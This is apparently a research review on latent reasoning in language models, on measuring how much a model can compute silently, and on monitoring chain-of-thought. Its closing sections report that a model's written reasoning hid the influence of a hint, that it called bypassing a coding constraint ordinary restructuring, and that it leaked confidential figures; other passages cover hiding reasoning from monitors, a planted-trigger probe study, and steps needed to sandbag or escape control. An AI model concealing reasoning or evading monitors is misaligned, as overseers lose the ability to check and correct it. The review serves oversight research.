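Models that work together usually exchange text, which limits them in the same way as writing down their own steps. Hao and colleagues cite a 2023 system by Pham and others in which several models debate a question through embeddings, the vectors that normally represent words at a model's input. An embedding doesn't have to match a single word, so a model unsure whether to answer "six" or "eight" could send a blend of the two. In text, it would have to pick one or use more words to express its uncertainty. The receiving model must be able to interpret the sender's embeddings, so this is easiest between copies of the same model.

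## Can latent reasoning be read?

Coconut and CODI, which replace written steps with a short chain of vectors, leave no text for an overseer to check. But the vectors are activations, so researchers can apply lenses, probes and interventions to them. On school math problems, the readings often contain the steps we would expect. It is harder to show that the model gets its answer from those steps. Most of the evidence also comes from small models that learned from written solutions.

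### Recovering the steps of a calculation

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. They applied the unembedding to each latent vector to get a ranked list of words. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. When the Coconut version of GPT-2 solved it, "30", "40" and "70" reached the top of the list in that order.

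To check many problems, the researchers wrote a program that works backwards from the answer. It looks for the result of each step among the ten highest-ranked words at some position, and for the numbers used in that step at earlier positions or in the question. The program found a complete valid solution for 93% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, and for 65% to 71% with the other three models. When they looked for solutions to unrelated problems instead, the best of five attempts succeeded only 2% to 8% of the time.

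These rates depend on letting the program take numbers from the question. Without that, the 93% rate falls to 65%, and the other models' rates fall to between 8% and 17%. Those models may still carry out every step, because a model can read the 10 and the 3 from the question through attention and doesn't need to store copies.

An overseer usually has no solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried a method that doesn't need one. They guessed which calculation produced a decoded number, changed one input in the question, and checked whether the decoded number changed as predicted. If "30" stands for 10 × 3, changing Carmen's 3 crosswords to 4 should turn it into "40". For Coconut on GPT-2, every step passed three such checks in 67% of correct answers. Wrong answers passed far less often, so a failed check could serve as a warning.

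Changing the question shows that a vector tracks a calculation, but the model may still compute its answer another way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the models use the steps they found.

### Does the answer depend on the vectors?

Aswal and colleagues looked for the same kind of intermediate results in the filler version of Coconut, which replaces the vectors with learned tokens. Overall, they found these results more often at the filler positions than in CODI's vectors. But removing the filler tokens lowered accuracy on GSM8K by only 5 percentage points, while removing CODI's vectors lowered it by 16. How easily we can read a position is therefore a poor guide to how much the answer depends on it.

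They also used patching, which avoids removing anything. They ran a model on one problem, saved its activations at the latent positions, and inserted them into a run on a problem with a different answer. On mathematics, inserting all the latent positions together moved the outputs of Coconut and CODI towards those for the first problem, more effectively than inserting activations from the question. This is good evidence that the vectors carry information used to produce the answer. Inserting activations at a single position had only a small effect, and on the logic puzzles in ProsQA, patching the latent positions had no effect.

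Vectors that the model doesn't need may still be able to influence it. Aswal and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA by amplifying the vector directions to which the training loss was most sensitive. At high strengths, this changed Coconut's answers much more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that influence is a matter of degree, which seems right, although some of the strengths they tested were far outside normal use.

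In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe latent vectors in models with up to 8 billion parameters as compressed, faithful versions of written steps. They trained a linear map to turn latent vectors into the activations a model has at the end of each written step. The map raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61 (a similarity of 1 means the vectors point the same way). But both sets of activations come from the same question, so part of the match may reflect the question and not the reasoning.

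Their own interventions only weakly support the word "faithful". Removing all the latent vectors changed the answer in 10.7% of cases. Transplanting the vectors from another problem changed it in 2.5%, compared with 95% for transplanted written steps. Small edits that pushed a vector towards the correct answer changed 21% to 24% of answers, so the vectors can affect the output. But the researchers chose those edits for their effect on the answer, and they could work even if the vectors contained no recognisable steps.

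Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, ran a similar test on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, either with written steps or with five Coconut vectors. The researchers then gave it the steps or vectors from a different question:

| Model | Written steps: own | Written steps: swapped | Vectors: own | Vectors: swapped |
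|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% | 43.4% | 60.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 25.3% | 39.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 37.3% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% | 23.7% | 74.4% | 71.0% |

Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy hardly changed when the models had the wrong vectors. They also edited activations to make the models treat harmful requests as safe, which succeeded in 12% to 58% of cases when they edited the written steps and 0% to 10% when they edited the vectors. They conclude that latent tokens are placeholders that don't encode reasoning.

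That conclusion is too broad. The researchers had fine-tuned these models on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles that Dilgren and Wiegreffe found Coconut can solve without its vectors. The models may never have learned to put anything useful in the vectors, and nothing in the exam questions or harmful requests would have changed that. The patching results on mathematics, by contrast, came from models trained on mathematics.

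### Searching several paths at once

The most ambitious claim about continuous thoughts is that they can follow several lines of reasoning at the same time. Suppose a puzzle says that every dax is a wug, every dax is a zug and every wug is a blicket, then asks whether Rex, a dax, is a blicket or a gorple. A written solution has to start with "wug" or "zug", and the wrong choice wastes steps. A vector could represent both:

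h = ½ v(wug) + ½ v(zug)

If the next run through the layers looks up what follows from each part of the first vector, the second vector will represent every category two steps from "dax", the third every category three steps away, and so on. This is called breadth-first search, and the blended state is called superposition. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) cites a theoretical construction by Hanlin Zhu and others that solves such puzzles this way with only two layers.

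Hao and colleagues thought Coconut was doing this on ProsQA. They switched the model back to text after one or more vectors and measured the probability of each category it might name next. At first, the probability was spread across several categories, and after more vectors it concentrated on those that led to the right answer.

Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in the filler version, which has no vectors to pass on. When they kept the vectors but mixed examples from other stages into each training stage, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore seems to come from the staged training, which deletes the first steps of a written solution and teaches the model to continue from the next one. A model that has learned to do this will give high probability to categories at the right distance, however it finds them.

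The models don't need the vectors on these puzzles either. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cut the latent reasoning short and found that Coconut and CODI rarely needed any of it to reach their final answer on ProsQA or PrOntoQA. Models that wrote out their steps needed 47% to 98% of those steps. They then trained models that could answer immediately, after written reasoning or after latent reasoning, so that all three modes had the same training data. On the puzzles, immediate answers were as accurate as Coconut's latent mode and within 0.4 points of CODI's. Even on mathematics, latent reasoning was clearly more accurate than immediate answers in only one of four models, CODI on GPT-2, where it added 5.9 points.

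Rizvi-Martel and colleagues reached a similar result with GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Removing Coconut's vectors lowered accuracy on ProsQA by at most one percentage point. When they read the vectors of the fine-tuned GPT-2 through the unembedding, the final answer already dominated at the first step. In a model that wrote its steps, the next category on the path dominated until near the end. The fine-tuned model had apparently computed the answer while processing the question and kept it through the later steps.

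They got a different result with small models trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA with a vocabulary of 40 tokens. At each step, the correct next category had the highest probability, but its wrong neighbours still had a substantial share of the probability. Removing the vectors cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%.

This is the best evidence for superposition, but it doesn't show that the models search in parallel, because a model that is merely unsure of the next category would also divide its probability among the neighbours. A better test would remove one candidate from a vector and check whether the model loses the paths that lead through that candidate. The drop to 13.8% also overstates what the vectors contribute, since the model never learned to answer without them.

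Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining discourages superposition because it rewards a model for committing to one next word. To test this, they gave Pythia-1B equal blends of several words. In its last layers, the readout narrowed to a few options. This narrowing grew gradually over pretraining and was absent in a copy with random weights. When researchers gave Claude a blend of two countries, its activations also settled on one.

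However, pretraining can't be the whole explanation. One small model first learned to write out its steps and then trained with vectors, and it still kept several candidates open. The from-scratch models were also trained on a different task, naming the nth category on the path after n vectors. That task may do more to make a model use its vectors than the staged training did.

The researchers also tested a much larger model, QwQ-32B, with Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training. Instead of the chosen word, it feeds the model a blend of word vectors weighted by each word's probability. Replacing the blend with its most likely word hardly changed the activations (average cosine similarity 0.996). But the average blend was only about as mixed as a 95% to 5% split between two words, and many blends combined punctuation marks or brackets, so they contained few alternative lines of reasoning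 for the model to explore.

Width also matters, because a wider vector can hold more candidates with less interference. At about 15 million parameters, a model with two wide layers scored 96% with its vectors and 31% without them. A model with twelve narrow layers gained almost nothing from its vectors, scoring 72% with them and 70% without. Large language models are far wider than either, so a lack of width probably isn't what stops them from using superposition.

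### Looking inside repeated layers

Huginn, Geiping and colleagues' recurrent-depth model, is a useful comparison because it learned from ordinary text and nobody trained its passes to reproduce written steps. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it problems such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer immediately. If Huginn works through the problem in order, "6" should rise in the readings before "7" does.

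Lu and colleagues read Huginn's activations with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which runs them through the model's last two layers before applying the unembedding. On 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer both rose quickly in the first passes, with the final answer ahead. In most examples, the two changed places around the sixth pass, and the researchers don't know why. In Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, the J-lens showed the intermediate results of a calculation in the right order.

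Huginn may have done little step-by-step reasoning for researchers to find. It solved only 19% of the full set of one-digit problems. On GSM8K without written steps, it scored 3.1% with 4 passes and 4.9% with 32, and increasing the number to 256 didn't help. With written steps, it scored 24.9% or 38.1%, depending on how strictly the researchers marked the answers.

The decoded tokens also depended on the lens. After the last of the four repeated layers, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits for the same activation. After the first repeated layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". An auditor who used one lens for every layer could easily mistake readable activations for noise.

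Later work suggests a reason. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) summarises an analysis of looped models in which each repeated layer settles near its own fixed point, so the activation follows a regular cycle. In Huginn, the activation can keep moving without settling completely. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined the mathematics problem on which Huginn's activation moved most and found that the layers' roles remained very consistent over 128 passes. Researchers could therefore try fitting a separate lens to each repeated layer and using it on every pass.

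A trained classifier can get useful information from Huginn's activations without translating them into words. In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) trained one to predict from the sequence of activations whether an answer would be correct. Its AUROC was close to 1.0 on simple word problems and about 0.8 on Python programming tasks. Some of this performance could come from recognising hard questions. But Du and colleagues also report that using the classifier to choose among several attempts at the same question improved accuracy, so it must detect something about the attempt itself. An overseer could use the classifier to flag answers that may be wrong, but not to see the reasoning behind them.

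### Planted immoral reasoning

An overseer might care more about whether latent reasoning is harmful than about its exact steps. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, tested whether a probe can detect this in a Coconut version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Ramjee used 12,000 social scenarios, 10,000 of them for training, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning that GPT-4o had written. Two special tokens in the prompt determined which reasoning and which action the model learned:

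| Tokens in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral actions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| T | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| O | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| T and O | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

The case that matters for oversight is prompts with only T, where the model has learned immoral reasoning but acts normally. Ramjee trained linear probes to distinguish prompts with both tokens from prompts with only O, then tested them on distinguishing prompts with only T from prompts with neither. All of the probes' training prompts contained O and none of their test prompts did, so they couldn't succeed by detecting O.

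The probe was right 89.4% of the time at the first latent vector. Its accuracy fell with each later vector, reaching 58.3% at the sixth, compared with 50% for chance. In the text, Ramjee claims more than 88% accuracy at all six positions, but that matches the results on the training conditions. Ramjee suggests that the model plans something immoral and then suppresses it, and recommends that monitors focus on the early vectors.

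A simpler explanation is that the probe may have detected a trace of the token T itself, since in both training and testing one group of prompts contained T and the other didn't. Such a trace could also fade from one vector to the next. A third token with no connection to immoral reasoning would make a good control. We also don't know that the immoral reasoning took place in the vectors, because the model could still read both tokens in the prompt while it wrote the answer. Swapping the vectors between prompts with and without T would test that. For now, the experiment shows that a probe can detect a planted condition that barely affects behaviour, but not that it can detect immoral reasoning.

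### Models with no written steps to imitate

Coconut and CODI are unusually well suited to a vocabulary readout. Both are trained using written solutions, which encourages their latent vectors to represent the same steps. Coconut also feeds back activations from the last layer, which the unembedding normally converts into token scores. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their results may be an artefact of training on written solutions, and the same methods may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

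The closest test of this used a model that had never been trained on language. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a recurrent-depth model with 30 million parameters on 2,000 invented facts about 200 entities. To answer a question, the model had to follow a chain of up to ten facts. The correct answer reached the top of the readout in at least 96% of cases at every chain length, typically on the first pass for the shortest chains and the fourth for the longest. The intermediate entities were not readable on any pass.

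This is a preprint by a single author about one very small model, and a trained probe might have found what the vocabulary readout missed. Lam-Muir also cites a looped model whose intermediate entities were readable on two-step questions, so whether they can be read depends on the training. Still, the model in this experiment reliably combined facts while the usual readout showed only the result.

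A large commercial model would fall somewhere between these cases. Training on a huge amount of human text seems to make some silent reasoning readable, even without written steps to copy. For example, the J-lens found "spider" in Claude's middle layers, though nobody had trained those layers to match a written solution. If a developer added latent reasoning to such a model, short stretches of it would probably be partly readable at first. But if further training rewarded only the final answer, the vectors could drift away from words, because nothing in the reward would keep them close.

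The small studies also give little reason to assume that latent reasoning stays readable at larger scale. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2 1B, the share of Coconut's reasoning that they could verify fell by up to 49 percentage points, though for CODI it changed by no more than 8. Coconut and CODI used only a handful of vectors, on problems with known solutions. If a model used thousands of vectors on a problem that nobody had solved, an auditor would have no expected steps to look for.

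Patching and swapping should carry over better, because they don't depend on the vocabulary. They can show that a stretch of latent reasoning affects the answer even when no lens can decode it, but an overseer would still need another way to find out what the reasoning is about.

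## How much can a model reason before it must write something down?

An ordinary transformer can take a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing it as text. In a 2025 paper on monitoring, Korbak and others concluded that a long enough chain of reasoning must pass through the text, where an overseer can read it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turned this argument into a measure that researchers can calculate for a given model.

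"Long" here means many steps in a row, each depending on the result of the one before. Adding up 1,000 numbers isn't long in this sense, because a model can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Complexity theorists believe that some problems have no such shortcut, however much a machine computes in parallel. One is a general form of planning, in which each choice affects the choices that follow.

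The argument implies that a model must write down long reasoning, but not that people will understand what it writes. In theory, a transformer could hide its reasoning in innocent-looking text, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite stress tests in which models that needed a chain of thought to do a task struggled to hide that reasoning from a monitor. The argument also doesn't cover tasks short enough for a single forward pass, so it matters how much reasoning a model can do in one.

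### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable point and the next, where each operation takes at most two numbers. They count operations rather than layers because developers don't agree on what a layer is, and an attention layer does more work in sequence than a simple matrix multiplication. In an ordinary language model, every written token is a readable point, so the chain can't be longer than one pass through the layers.

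Multiplying two numbers adds one step to the chain, and so does applying a function to a single number. Adding up n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because the additions can happen in pairs. Take a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a function, which takes 1 + 1 = 2 steps.
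- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a function, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds up the products, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

The total is 9. Another arrangement of operations might compute the same function in fewer steps, and the formal definition uses the shortest arrangement of reasonable size. Without the size limit, any computation would look shallow, because a gigantic table could list the answer to every possible input. Finding the shortest arrangement is usually intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds, calculated from one arrangement known to work.

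Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out these bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the length of the text in tokens:

| Model | Bound for a text of T tokens | Bound at the maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to 20 steps.

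Depth figures depend heavily on the rules for what counts as one step. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counts any function of two 32-bit numbers as one step, which merges many operations, and gets 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B instead of 4,490. A depth figure is therefore useful mainly for comparing models under the same rules.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates a bound in seconds. Its results for Gemma are about 28% higher than the hand calculations because it misses some ways to shorten the chain. For a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active for each token, the program gave 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than ordinary ones, which makes sense because experts run in parallel and add parameters without adding steps. But the comparison doesn't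 isolate the effect of the experts. The mixture-of-experts model had only 28 layers, fewer than even Gemma 3 4B with its 34, and the number of layers matters a lot. The calculation also used a text of 512 tokens for that model and the maximum length for Gemma, though this matters little, since the hand formula for Gemma 3 12B gives 8,626 at 512 tokens.

### Designs that remove the limit

The same method shows how depth grows in other designs. With L layers, T tokens of text and vectors of D numbers, and leaving out constant factors:

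| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each position to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous thought with N latent steps | N × L × (log T + log D) |
| Memory that stores activations between tasks | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

In an ordinary transformer, the number of silent steps that can be chained together grows only with the logarithm of the text length, T. In a recurrent network, a text of 100,000 tokens allows a chain of about 100,000 silent steps. Some recurrent designs are shallower than this suggests. Redwood Research notes that Mamba, a well-known example, passes a hidden state along in practice, but a much shallower parallel computation would give the same result. It therefore counts Mamba as only moderately deeper than a transformer.

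For continuous thought, the opaque depth depends on whether the vectors count as readable. If a lens could reliably translate them, the depth would be only that of a single run. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume for this calculation that the vectors are not readable. This seems the safer assumption, because the readings carried over poorly from GPT-2 to a larger model. Redwood Research counts a token as readable if its meaning comes from training on material that people can understand. Under this rule, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if further training turns it into gibberish, so a model can have low opaque depth and still be hard to monitor.

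### A looped model in layers

For looped models, a rough count of layers is often enough. Suppose a model has 60 layers and its developer changes it to run the middle 20 three times:

20 + 3 × 20 + 20 = 100 layers, and 100 / 60 ≈ 1.67

This gives the same ratio as the formal measure if every layer has the same depth. Redwood Research's approximate formula for an ordinary transformer is

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

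with both logarithms rounded up. With vectors of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82 steps. The original model has a depth of about 4,920 and the looped one about 8,200, which is again 1.67 times as much. The layer count ignores the steps needed to choose the output word, and it fails when some layers are much deeper than others.

Redwood Research estimates that the depth of ordinary frontier models grows by about 22% a year, so a 1.67-fold increase would equal about two and a half years of growth. But looping doesn't have to increase depth, since a developer could replace 120 different layers with two passes through 60.

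OpenAI has given only a rough indication of the depth of GPT-6 Astra, which may be a looped model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of computation in its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to Redwood Research, Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the OpenAI models just before it, because those may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

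### Shared cached activations

Counting passes per word can badly underestimate the depth of a looped model, depending on how it stores its activations. Attention reads cached activations from earlier positions. If the model keeps a separate cache for each pass, the first pass at a new position can read only what the first pass computed at earlier positions. Information then never moves from a later pass to an earlier one, so the number of passes limits the depth.

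Geiping and colleagues' recurrent-depth model can save memory by sharing a cache between passes. If the model makes ten passes for each word but has room to store the results of only five, the sixth pass overwrites the stored result of the first. The first pass on the next word then reads the result of the previous word's sixth pass from that slot. The model can build on that result for five more passes before storing the updated result for the word after.

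The chain therefore grows by about five passes with every word. After 1,000 words it could be about 5,000 passes long, even though the model never made more than ten at any position. The model would still have to write 1,000 words, but they could be filler while the reasoning continued in the cache. Geiping and colleagues note that sharing creates a computation deeper than the number of passes, but nobody has shown that a model uses this extra depth for reasoning of this length.

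Pachocki didn't specify whether he meant depth per word or depth over a whole text. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how Astra stores its activations, so outsiders can't rule out this kind of sharing.

### Time horizons without a chain of thought

Depth limits how much a model could reason without writing anything down, but a model may use little of that depth. To find out what models actually do, researchers tell them to answer immediately and check that they produced no reasoning tokens. They summarise the results as a no-chain-of-thought time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model gets right half the time without writing any reasoning.

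To estimate it, they fit an S-shaped curve to the results of many tests:

probability of success = σ(−a × ln(t / h))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and a sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, that probability is σ(0) = 0.5.

*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) estimated this horizon at 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. Subramani describes the earlier trend as a doubling about once a year and puts models before Astra at two to three minutes. *Think Fast* predicted that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

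*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up by the same team, puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It also cites a 30-minute estimate from the UK AI Security Institute, based only on mathematics. If these figures are right, Astra reached in 2026 roughly the horizon the team had expected around 2030.

The estimate relies on a questionable assumption, because Astra did too well on the available tests. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 tests, and the main fit, which used the 31 with short answers, gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every question. This lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes. Other choices for the number and length of the imaginary tests gave median estimates from 13 minutes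 to 1.6 hours.

One commenter on the post objected that Astra might well succeed on some tasks of two to four hours, and concluded only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes, which seems safer. The S-shaped curve doesn't describe Astra's results well. Even the adjusted curve, with the fitted value of a = 0.554, predicts a success rate of about 20% on four-hour tasks, where the researchers had assumed zero.

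The results vary widely between tests:

| Test, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

On sudoku, Astra's horizon was about a minute and a half, compared with 24 minutes on competition mathematics. Its overall horizon for an 80% success rate was also only one to two minutes. The instruction used to suppress Astra's reasoning worked well but differed from the one given to earlier models. The researchers doubt that this difference affects the comparison much.

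### A ladder of questions

Subramani tested Astra's silent reasoning more directly in September 2026, using questions that require several facts in sequence. He wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or 540 samples per model. He instructed the models to give their final answer immediately, and OpenAI's service reported zero reasoning tokens for every sample.

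One set of questions forms a ladder. The easiest asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave his name to Belgrade's airport. The model has to identify the inventor, count the letters and find the element. The harder versions don't name Belgrade and describe it in more and more steps:

| How the question describes the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
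|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but with "the longest river flowing through Ulm" for the Danube | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% | 20 |

A model could try to skip the geography, since few international airports are named after an inventor, but that shortcut would work equally well on all four questions, so it can't explain why Astra's accuracy fell. The drop to 20% is too large to be chance, though the difference between 70% and 62% could be. Each row repeats a single question, so the percentages don't show how well the models would do on other questions with the same number of steps.

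Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of them need fairly rare facts, and Sol's at two or three. Neither model solved a puzzle that required working out a cipher from an example. Subramani calls the study unsystematic and thinks the step counts in his charts may be off by one.

Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups perfectly in the time-horizon tests, but it struggles with five facts stored in its weights. The number of steps in a question isn't always the number a model must do in a row. If a prompt lists where every link leads, different positions can join neighbouring links at the same time, which reduces a chain of ten to about four rounds. With facts stored in its weights, the model has to do the lookups in order, because it can't look up the river until it has found the city.

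### Why did Astra improve so much?

Subramani first suspected contamination, meaning that OpenAI had trained Astra on the test problems. Contamination could still have inflated the time horizon, which comes from public tests. But it explains the ladder poorly, because he made up those questions himself. The training data almost certainly doesn't include the complete chains, though it certainly includes the individual facts.

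OpenAI attributes the change to greater intelligence, not to recurrence or to training against the chain of thought. Subramani objects that this doesn't explain anything, because some specific mechanism must allow more hidden steps. But greater intelligence could produce a large jump without any extra depth by improving recall. A model that gets each fact right 70% of the time will complete a chain of five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵). At 95% per fact, it will succeed 77% of the time.

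Sol's results don't fit this explanation very well. It scored 30% on three steps, which corresponds to 67% per step, so it should have scored about 20% with one more step. Instead, it scored 0 out of 50. Finding the capital farthest down the Danube may be harder than the other steps, but a model that had run out of layers would also fail suddenly.

Looping could explain a large improvement from a modest increase in depth. A transformer stores much of its factual knowledge in particular layers. If it computes "Ulm" only after passing the layers that store facts about Ulm's rivers, it can't look up the Danube in the same pass. Looping sends it through those layers again, and the vector carried into the second pass can hold far more information than a written word. Subramani considers this explanation plausible, and concludes that OpenAI should worry more about looped models even if their depth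 stays within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The explanation also fits experiments by Zhu and colleagues, in which looping made small models better at combining facts but not at storing them.

No public experiment separates these causes, because Astra and Sol probably differ in size, training data and much else. Developers could test the role of looping by training two otherwise similar models of equal depth, one with loops and one without, and giving both the same chains of facts.

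How much the improvement matters for safety depends on how many steps a harmful plan requires. Subramani guesses that a model needs at most three steps to deliberately underperform on a test in a simple way, more to do so undetected, and many more to escape its developer's control. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) similarly suggests that the risk of Astra evading monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

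### Depth as a proxy

Depth alone can be a misleading measure of how much a model can reason before it writes something down. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, repeats a small rescaling calculation enough times to add about 12,200 steps to its longest chain. Each of these calculations takes in only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so it can't contain any reasoning. Redwood Research considers the resulting high figure a flaw in its measure. Geiping and colleagues' model runs through 132 layers, but without written steps it solved fewer than 5% of school mathematics problems.

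A model can also improve without any extra depth. In the time-horizon study, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt as filler raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by 12 percentage points. The numbers contained no information about the problem and barely lengthened the chain of operations. They probably helped by giving Astra more positions at which to compute in parallel. On one test of strategic reasoning, however, ten filler numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points.

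Testing what a model can do without written reasoning avoids these problems, but the result depends on how researchers prompt the model, and the model might perform below its ability, deliberately or not. For a finished model, such tests still seem a better guide than depth. Depth is more useful before training, when developers are choosing a design and have no model to test.

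## What is gained and lost when a model reasons less in text?

At the start of September 2026, press reports said that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with repeated layers, and OpenAI's own tests showed that the model's written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's. No public evidence shows that the repeated layers caused this difference.

### What OpenAI has said about Astra's design

On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra uses recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that the report relied on an anonymous person who knew about the model's development. The report likened the design to Geiping and colleagues' recurrent-depth model and said that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought readable, according to the blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s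 recurrent architecture?*

Within hours, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny that Astra repeats layers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...* that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping, which implies that Astra loops to some extent. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

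Outsiders therefore don't know which of Astra's layers repeat, how many times they repeat, or whether OpenAI can change that number after training. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* gives three or four passes as a guess. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, objected that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" for the number of passes, which OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. Some looped models, including Geiping and colleagues', have such a dial.

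Greenblatt also asked whether Astra's silent reasoning had improved faster than the trend, and it seems to have. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate for Astra on mathematics is 30 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though contamination may have inflated Astra's figure.

Looped models can still write out their reasoning. Geiping and colleagues' model showed its working on mathematics problems, and Astra writes a chain of thought. Some press coverage made looping sound more drastic than it is, such as Kahn's claim that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer.

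### How much harder Astra is to monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two groups of tests, one in which nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything and one in which OpenAI did. The first group builds on OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Astra does a task, and a monitor (here GPT-5.6 Sol) answers a question about what it did, such as whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a coding problem. The score is

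share of real cases caught × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nobody.

OpenAI gave the monitor only the chain of thought, only the actions and final answers, or all of these together. With only the chain of thought, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It also did worse on Astra when it had all the material. The main reason is that Astra writes shorter chains of thought, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of equal length, most of the gap disappeared on the longer ones.

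On two tests, it didn't. In one, researchers added a patient's opinion to health questions, which shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a reason that looked independent of the opinion, much as in the earlier experiments with hints. Astra's wording can also be milder than Sol's. When Astra worked around a constraint in a coding task, it often described this as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing the constraint.

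The monitor did better on Astra than on Sol when it was given only actions and final answers. Part of this is a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged a hint. Another part came from a test in which both models leaked confidential figures but Astra hid them less skilfully.

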